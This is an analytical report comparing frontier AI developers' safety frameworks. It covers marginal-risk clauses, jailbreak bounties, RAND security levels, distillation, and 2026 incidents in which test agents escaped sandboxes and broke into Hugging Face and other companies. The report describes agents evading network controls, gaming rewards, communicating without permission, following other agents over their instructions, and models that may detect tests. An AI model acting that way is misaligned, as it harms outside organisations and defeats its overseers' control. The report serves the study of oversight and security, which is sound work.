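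Anthropic accepts that one developer's idea of a good assessment may be very different from another's. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. Google DeepMind also admits that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. GovAI's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticised the company's continued reliance on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

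Safety cases could help, because an outside reviewer can check a written argument step by step. Google DeepMind already requires them at its critical levels. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, still called them an "aspirational north star". It said that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is a challenge, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

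### Absolute, residual and marginal risk

Even if a developer set a precise limit, it would still have to choose which risk to compare with that limit. It could use its model's absolute risk, which is all the residual risk left after safeguards, or its marginal risk, which is only the part that the model adds to the risk from other developers' models. Anthropic promises to analyse "remaining absolute risk", meaning it does not subtract the risk from other developers' models.

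In an invented example, a company has built a model that can help people make weapons. It has promised not to release any model expected to cause more than 20 deaths a year. A rival already sells a similar model with weak safeguards, and misuse of that model is expected to cause 500 deaths a year.

- Without safeguards, people misusing the company's model would cause 400 deaths a year.
- Safeguards prevent three-quarters of these, so the residual risk is 100.
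- Of those 100 deaths, 90 would happen anyway, because the attackers would turn to the rival's model.
- The marginal risk is therefore 10, and the total for the world rises from 500 to 510.

The model fails on absolute risk, because 100 is above the limit of 20, but it passes on marginal risk with 10.

The hardest of these numbers to estimate is the 90 deaths that would have happened anyway, because the company would have to know how many attackers would switch to the rival's model and how many of them would succeed. If only 70 of the deaths would have happened anyway, the marginal risk would be 30 and the model would fail on both counts.

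### Standards that depend on rivals

OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support its claim that they are.

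If the company in the example relaxed its safeguards so that they prevented only half of the 400 deaths, its residual risk would be 200 deaths. Nine in ten of those would still happen anyway, so the marginal risk would be 20 and the world's total would rise from 510 to 520. OpenAI doesn't define "meaningfully", so it would have to decide whether ten more deaths a year counted.

Other companies' models also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from those models whenever it judges a set of safeguards. The conditions for adjusting a requirement don't apply to that judgement.

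Google DeepMind makes a similar comparison for misuse, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. It doesn't promise to announce when it has relied on this reasoning or to stay more protective than its rivals. It leaves rivals' models out of the factors it uses to judge safeguards against misalignment, which makes sense because a worse model at another company wouldn't reduce the damage from a model that sabotages Google's research.

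Anthropic separates its own plans from recommendations that it says it can't follow alone. It also makes promises that apply only in certain situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
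| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

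The promises to delay don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic was preparing for when it changed its policy. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

If Anthropic goes ahead in such a race and justifies this partly by marginal risk, it must explain the decision in a Risk Report that compares its models and safeguards with its competitors', sets out any benefits of continuing, and describes what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk is a major part of the justification, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with power over who sits on the board. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small.

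When it is unclear what competitors are doing, OpenAI's requirements stay in place because it needs confirmation before relaxing them, but Anthropic tends to remain free to continue because its promises to delay apply only when there is clear or strong evidence. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information and have to use its best judgement.

### The arguments for and against these clauses

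The main argument for such clauses is that a company controls only its own models. In the example, people misusing the model would cause 100 deaths, but withholding it would save only 10 lives a year. The company might also give up safety research it could have done with a leading model. Google DeepMind likewise argues that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. Conditional promises could even encourage caution, because if every developer will match the others' precautions, none has to fear losing its position by being careful.

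The argument against them is that risks can look small to each company and still be large in total. If the rival in the example improved its safeguards until its model was as safe as the company's, either model alone would lead to 100 deaths a year. Both together would lead to 110, because most attackers need only one. Each company could truthfully say that withdrawing its model would save only 10 lives a year, so both would pass the limit of 20 despite the 110 deaths.

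Marginal risk clauses also weaken the fixed baselines in the capability thresholds. If a company judges its safeguards by comparing its model with current rival models, each new model can seem to add only a little risk.

The case for these clauses is strongest when a very similar model is already freely available and attackers can easily switch to it. It is much weaker for the company with the most capable model, since its users can do things they couldn't do elsewhere. OpenAI's conditions are better than Google DeepMind's looser comparison because a public acknowledgement at least lets others dispute the company's reasoning.

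### Testing safeguards against misuse

All these judgements depend on knowing how well the safeguards work. For a classifier, testers can measure how many harmful requests it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks. OpenAI also suggests measuring how much effort red-teamers need for each success, how many accounts they can create without detection, and how long the company takes to fix a new jailbreak.

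A refusal rate alone is a poor measure of how well a model withstands a persistent attacker. If a model refused 91.5% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in five attempts about 36% of the time (1 − 0.915⁵), and at least once in ten attempts about 59% of the time. These aren't estimates for Astra, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has classifiers and monitoring behind the model's own refusals. But repeated attempts can succeed even when a model refuses most of them, so developers also need people to attack the whole system over a long period.

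Bug bounties are one way to arrange this. Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic offers rewards for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get a model to break its rules whatever the question. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous than a trick that works once, because an attacker who needs help with many steps can use it for all of them.

In an earlier Anthropic challenge, 339 participants tried to get past eight levels and had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model. HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's bounty programme, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that four teams earned $55,000 between them. One passed every level with a universal jailbreak, one did so with a borderline-universal jailbreak, and the other two used several different jailbreaks. The safeguards therefore resisted most participants,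 but one capable team might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

If a bounty produces no jailbreaks, the safeguards might be strong, or the reward might be too low to attract the best attackers. Anthropic therefore also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks and leaked login details, which can reveal attacks that nobody has reported for a reward.

### Anthropic's automated attacker

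In 2026 Anthropic tested whether an automated system could match or exceed the collective ability of all its bounty participants to find jailbreaks that got past its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company set this goal on February 19, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. It would judge success by whether the system's findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the participants' findings. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed.

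Anthropic completed the goal on October 6 and announced the result on October 19. It compared the system with participants in the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. The system attacked three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions the participants had received, which made 24 combinations of question and classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 combinations and tied it in the other (Anthropic, 2026). It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

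The test was demanding because it compared the system with the best submission on each question, and a different person could have been the best each time. But Anthropic built the system and the classifiers and judged the result. The comparison covered only biological weapons, although the original goal mentioned chemical weapons too. Anthropic said in October that it planned to publish a more detailed account, which would be more useful if it explained how the company scored the submissions and how many were complete jailbreaks.

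The result reflects well on Anthropic's testing, but it is much less informative about whether the classifiers are good enough. If an automated system can do better in two days than the best bounty hunters did in months, surviving a bounty was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. An attacker might build a similar system. Anthropic has also promised to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, and to check that fairly, it would have to run the new attacks against both.

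### Testing a model's own tendencies

A model might also cause harm without a malicious user, so developers test its tendencies as well as its capabilities. OpenAI gave Astra some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a cyber test, and added honeypots, which were tempting targets in the surrounding security systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the honeypots in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

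In another test, an automated reviewer had just blocked one of the model's actions. The model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer alternative. It failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a misconfigured system to get around the reviewer. OpenAI reported that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

A model that never misbehaves in tests may still have a tendency to misbehave. If it misbehaved in none of 300 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100, and a widely used model performs far more than 300 tasks. A model might also behave well because it recognises the test. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will always have a strong argument that sabotage is unlikely, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

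Anthropic tries to deal with this problem by deliberately training some models to be misaligned and checking whether its assessments can detect them. It also uses interpretability, a set of methods for examining what happens inside a model, to look for evidence that the model's behaviour doesn't reveal. Its goal for October 1, 2026 included both, along with checking a sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave.

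On October 19 Anthropic reported mixed results and retired the goal in that form. Interpretability had become an important part of its assessments. The company had used misaligned models to challenge its own arguments, but less than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking the training data, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. That may mean the data were clean or that both kinds of review miss the same problems.

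Monitoring is a second safeguard in case a model's good behaviour in tests doesn't carry over to real use. OpenAI released Astra with classifiers that check its reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. The company says the classifiers can't replace good alignment as models become more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that newer models are harder to monitor. This will make it harder for developers to justify a release by promising to catch a model that misbehaves.

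## What does security protect, and against which attackers?

Most frameworks use "security" mainly to mean protecting model weights from theft, because developers can't control a stolen copy. Classifiers, account bans and monitoring run on the developer's own computers, so they don't restrict someone who has copied the weights. A thief can also train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 policy that removing safeguards this way is probably easy, so a model with public weights might never pass the company's tests for misuse. A developer also can't take back a stolen copy, though it can fix a jailbreak after finding it.

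*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) also gives an economic reason to protect weights. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief could therefore generate a million words with a stolen model for under $7. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had already leaked irreversibly.

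Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's design, but a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a security team has some chance of noticing when someone copies them out. But defining security as preventing theft leaves out attackers who don't steal anything, such as a saboteur who tampers with the training data. RAND's study excludes these attackers, as well as models whose weights the developer has published, since those weights are no longer secret.

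### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. It based the five levels on those estimates.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the controls RAND lists |
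|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of defence |
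| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the controls of the levels below it. A company can't make up for a gap in one place by spending more in another. For example, a thief could steal a copy forgotten on an old test machine even if the company encrypts its main servers.

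The SL4 limit on outgoing data, for example, is set in hardware, so an intruder who takes over the software still can't raise it. If the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a model whose weights take up 2 terabytes. At 10 kilobytes per second, it would take more than six years. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such a limit is practical for a model with many customers, since the answers it sends them are also outgoing data. If a service sent out 600 gigabytes of answers a day, a thief who hid the weights in 1% of that traffic would have all of them in about eleven months.

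RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5, the top level, "is currently not possible." An SL5 company would keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, but its customers need to reach the model online. RAND didn't think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary hardware still had to be developed, and companies would probably need help from the national security community. The experts disagreed most about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

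The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to make the top level, SL5, possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that a company could activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Each set of weights would stay inside a single building, and large transfers would use encrypted physical media. This might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. An essay for the think tank IFP, which shares authors with the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach the same level.

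### What the companies have promised

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). Its current policy says only that these include "a number of noteworthy security controls". An earlier version, from May 2025, listed the attackers that the ASL-3 standard was meant to stop: criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can devise new attacks. Anthropic's reason was that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to what these attackers could already do.

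ASL-3 is therefore close to RAND's SL3 in protecting against outside attackers, but it covers fewer insiders. The similar names can mislead because Anthropic's numbers refer to its own standards, not RAND's scale.

| Developer and trigger | Security | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | ASL-3 protections | Commitment to maintain or improve |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | At least ASL-3 protections | Commitment |
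| | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation for the industry |
| Anthropic, automated research | Ambitious security research, and central logs of AI development | Company plan |
| | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation for the industry |
| OpenAI, High capability | A list of required practices | Commitment, with no attacker strength given |
| OpenAI, Critical capability | Further controls during development | Commitment, with the controls left to a later update |
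| Google DeepMind, cyberattack | Level 2+ | Recommendation |

Anthropic used to promise stronger security for models that could automate AI research. Under its May 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which would protect model weights from states. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends similar protection for the whole industry but doesn't commit to providing it on its own. Its own plan for such models includes "moonshot" research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic sets out such work in a roadmap whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

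The older policy also had stricter consequences. If Anthropic couldn't meet the ASL-3 standard for a model that needed it, or find an equally strong temporary measure, it committed to deleting the model's weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the standard was in place.

OpenAI requires many security practices for High models, including layered defences, strict limits on access, security staff on call around the clock, and regular outside audits. An auditor could check whether each practice exists. But OpenAI refers only to "external and internal adversaries" without saying how strong they might be, so carrying out every practice would not establish whether its security is closer to SL2 or SL4. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, these controls are the only response that a High rating for AI self-improvement triggers.

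Google DeepMind's level 2+ falls between SL2 and SL3, because it adds some protection to level 2 against insiders and well-resourced criminals but none against states.

None of the three companies has therefore firmly committed to stopping a foreign intelligence service that sets out to steal its weights. This is defensible for models that help beginners make known weapons, since a state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from the theft. It is harder to defend for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Intelligence agencies want that ability, and even a capable agency could use a stolen copy to run more operations at once.

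### Employees and AI systems as insiders

Attackers can get the weights through a company's own staff by bribing or blackmailing an employee who has access, getting a spy hired, or stealing an employee's login. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. RAND leaves them out of SL2 but calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, a company reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and makes the rest work through software that restricts copying. Some experts thought the number with access had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or infeasible.

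Anthropic's May 2025 policy calls insiders "sophisticated" if they have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and "basic" otherwise. The distinction doesn't depend on technical skill, so a gifted hacker in the sales department without such access would be basic. ASL-3 covers only basic insiders. Before this version, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from ASL-3, meaning people working for or under pressure from a government.

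Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. For known weapons, it worried about many people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. It also thought too few employees could steal the weights to significantly affect the risk. For automated research, its main concern was sabotage by AI systems, which doesn't generally depend on stolen weights.

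The first argument is reasonable about likelihood but gives too little weight to how long the harm would last. If one engineer posted the weights online, everyone would have access to a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't correct this as it could a jailbreak. Few employees could steal the weights, but a criminal group needs to recruit only one of them. Still, some engineers have to work on the systems that hold the weights, and stopping all of them from stealing would require much more intrusive controls. It is better for the company to state the exclusion openly than to promise to stop all insiders when it couldn't.

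The SL5 draft proposes sorting staff into five grades and vetting them more thoroughly as their access increases. At the highest grade, staff would work in pairs in the most sensitive areas. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private substitute for government security clearance, but they aren't sure it would be enough.

The draft also treats an AI model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out of the company as a distinct kind of insider. Many defences against state attackers would also help against such a model, and the draft has no measures designed only for AI systems.

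OpenAI introduced new security controls in August 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face. It now requires stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code. It has also added network controls so that one compromised program should not, by itself, reach the internet or other internal networks. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stronger protection of model weights among the stricter requirements for Astra and other cyber models.

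Anthropic's plan for automated research also covers both human and AI insiders. Anthropic would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems.

### Which parts of security can be measured?

Security staff can easily check whether a control exists, for example whether every login needs a second factor, but establishing that the control works takes longer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites SOC 2 Type II audits, which examine how controls operated over a period of time, and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These can show that a company manages its security in an orderly way, but not where that security falls on RAND's scale.

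A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, comes closer to measuring which attackers a company could stop. For SL3, RAND recommends hiring a well-funded, elite outside team that has access to the system's design and code and also tests for insider threats. For SL4, it recommends that testers try to steal the model's weights. As in tests of a model's abilities, the testers' success is more informative than their failure. If a good team fails after six weeks, criminals with similar skills and the same time would probably fail too, but an intelligence agency could keep trying for years.

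Attackers' capabilities also change. IFP's essay warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. A defence that stopped criminal groups in 2024 might not stop the same groups once they can use a model to find unknown flaws, so a company could fall to a lower level on RAND's scale without weakening any of its controls. A good test should therefore give testers current models. OpenAI announced on November 2, 2026 that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's own models to challenge its defences.

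Companies can also measure how quickly they detect an intrusion. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the Hugging Face hack until a week after it happened. In August, OpenAI set a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The target is clear, but OpenAI could meet it every time and still miss a theft that the system didn't detect.

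Undetected theft is the hardest part of security to measure, because a thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place and working. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. A company that knows of no theft may therefore have good security, or it may have failed to detect a theft.

An invented example shows how much depends on detection. Suppose a company faces a 10% chance each year that somebody steals its weights, and would notice 30% of such thefts. In 1,000 such years:

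- Thieves would succeed in 100 years, and the company would notice 30 of the thefts.
- The other 970 years would seem quiet, but 70 of them would include a theft.
- After a quiet year, the chance that a theft has happened is therefore about 7% (70 ÷ 970), only a little below the original 10%.

If the company noticed 95% of thefts, only 5 of the 905 years in which it noticed none would include one, so the chance of a missed theft in such a year would fall to about 0.6%. A company can estimate its detection rate by staging thefts and counting how many its security staff catch. Without that estimate, a company's statement that it knows of no theft is weak evidence that none occurred.

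### What companies say about meeting their own standards

OpenAI promises to publish summaries of its security findings, the fixes it makes and key measurements from its audits. Its Frontier Governance Framework describes many controls, including encrypted weights, a requirement that several people approve access, and staff screening, but doesn't say which attackers those controls have withstood. Anthropic promises that each Risk Report will describe the security measures for the models it covers and discuss how effective they are, although the company may redact sensitive details. Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic planned to share its security audit findings with management but didn't promise to publish them.

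Outsiders therefore learn more about which controls a company has than about how well they work. Basic controls may also be less common than the policies suggest. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. Keeping weights this way would not meet even SL2 in RAND's benchmark.

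RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly share everything about their defences. But a company could publish how strong an attacker its testers imitated, and whether the testers reached the weights, without explaining how its defences work.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers. This technique, called distillation, is legitimate, and developers often use it with their own models. The complaints are about companies that secretly use it with a competitor's model.

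Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with its model Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek. In some, Claude graded answers against a list of criteria, and DeepSeek could use the grades to train its own model. Just Security reports that MiniMax ran a much larger campaign, with over 13 million exchanges aimed at coding and the use of software tools. Google complained of similar campaigns against its Gemini models, one of which sent more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

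The US government now treats the copying of AI models as a security problem. ASIS International describes a White House memo from April 2026 that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

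Guarding the weights doesn't help against these attackers, because they use the model as customers do. RAND suggests limiting each account's use of the model, but attackers can open more accounts. Just Security describes one network that ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its copying with unrelated requests. If a company spread 13 million exchanges over 20,000 accounts, each account would average 650, which an ordinary user could easily reach.

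Distillation leaves more evidence than stealing a file, because every request passes through the developer's servers. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies. A developer can count the requests but can't easily tell how much the rival's model gained from them.

Security commitments offer little protection against distillation, in which a developer copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In October 2024 Anthropic removed protection against distillation from its ASL-2 standard because the models under that standard had not reached dangerous capability thresholds. Anthropic said distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but its ASL-3 standard of May 2025 still focused on the theft of weights. A company could meet that standard in full while a competitor used its model's answers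 to build a similar model and chose its own safeguards.

Rivals can also steal the methods behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain a developer's techniques and know-how, and proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting them. These secrets are spread across code, documents and people's memories, so a company can't secure them in one place as it can with weights. Limiting outgoing data might delay the theft of weights for years, but it wouldn't stop an engineer from describing a new training method to a friend at another company.

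## Is an AI agent that breaks into other systems a safety failure or a security failure?

Security commitments mostly concern attackers who try to get into a developer's systems. But in 2026, AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, left test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' computers. Besides protecting model weights from outsiders, security now has to cover containment, which means keeping a model inside the environment where its developer runs it.

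### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running the hacking test ExploitGym in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. To measure the agents' full ability, it had turned off the safeguards that protect its public models. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found unauthorised ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

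| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this at about the same time |
| June 27 | An alert leads security staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advise that nobody needs to stop it |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and resumes its cyber tests two days later |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access |
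| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and announces its involvement |

When Hugging Face made its announcement, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's technical report found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

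### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that agents in six of those runs had broken into the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular.

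| Model | Harm | What the model did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's infrastructure | Considered the possibility, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation |
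| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the system was real and stopped |

Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Meta has also disclosed that a model accessed a real organisation's systems during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

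### Did the companies break their promises?

The incidents did not clearly breach the usual standards. The agents took no model weights, so RAND's levels don't apply directly. No customer misused a product, because the companies were running their own tests and had deliberately turned off the usual safeguards. The damage was far below what OpenAI counts as severe harm.

OpenAI's agents escaped during development, where its Preparedness Framework has a gap. The framework requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, but requires them during development only for a Critical one. The research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High. If the research model was also High, OpenAI could keep testing it indefinitely without triggering the pre-deployment rule. OpenAI's security practices for High models would still apply, but they don't specify how strong an attacker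 they must stop, so the agents' success doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI violated them.

The clauses on misaligned systems fit these events better, but they require little. OpenAI's Research Categories for misalignment set no threshold. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on wide access to sensitive assets, which the models lacked in these tests because Anthropic ran them on separate infrastructure. The same models could still cross the threshold in other work, and their conduct in the tests would then be relevant to Anthropic's Risk Reports.

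*All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes an older Anthropic clause that called for the company to make the case that it had reduced the risks from "models pursuing misaligned goals" to acceptable levels. That wording would still have left room for dispute, since Anthropic found no evidence that any of its models had pursued a goal of its own.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers some internal deployment, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The incident resembled that risk, but it happened during a test, which may not count as deployment. In November OpenAI distinguished research, where it trains and tests models in isolation, from internal deployment, where staff use them for ordinary work. By that distinction, the agents were still in research when they entered Hugging Face's systems. A rule that applied whenever a model can run code or use tools would cover such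 tests.

### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. On August 18 it announced stronger sandboxes, tighter network controls and fewer standing permissions. It had also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold.

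OpenAI also began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI later calculated that its newer monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

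In August OpenAI had also promised that its rewritten Preparedness Framework would cover these safeguards across training and deployment, but by early December no new version had appeared.

The closest substitute is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises it in detail. OpenAI now trains frontier models offline, monitors all their activity in research, and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. It reviews each model and its safeguards before moving the model to the next stage. These measures are much more specific than the 2025 framework's rules for development, but OpenAI hasn't added them to that framework, so it could drop one without breaching the framework.

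### Containment as ordinary computer security

The incidents can be treated as computer security failures, whatever the agents were trying to do. Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own cases, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). Its models reached the internet through an open connection. OpenAI's agents had to defeat controls, but staff had seen warning signs in May and June and let the work continue.

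This reading spreads responsibility among everyone who secures a system. Irregular shared in the misunderstanding over internet access, and both Hugging Face and the maker of a program in OpenAI's sandbox had flaws to fix. Anthropic nevertheless says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Such rules would make attacks harder, but they are a poor basis for dividing blame, since Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test.

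OpenAI should measure whether the barriers hold and how quickly staff respond when they don't. It can test the barriers by attacking them with its own models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported in October that those models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

On September 20, an agent in training sent a question to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the network. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the work for two and a half hours. OpenAI gives staff 30 minutes to dismiss the most serious kind of alert before they pause the activity, so if this was one, they far exceeded the limit. The 35-second switch would not have prevented the delay, because the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the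 order. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

Measures that protect a model's weights from theft don't necessarily contain an agent. Limiting outgoing data to 10 kilobytes per second would delay the theft of weights for years, but an agent could still send a page of text in less than a second, which may be enough to attack another company.

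### Containment as evidence about behaviour

Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of them recognised that they had no permission to do so. One paused over this, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to four patterns: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of the probing.

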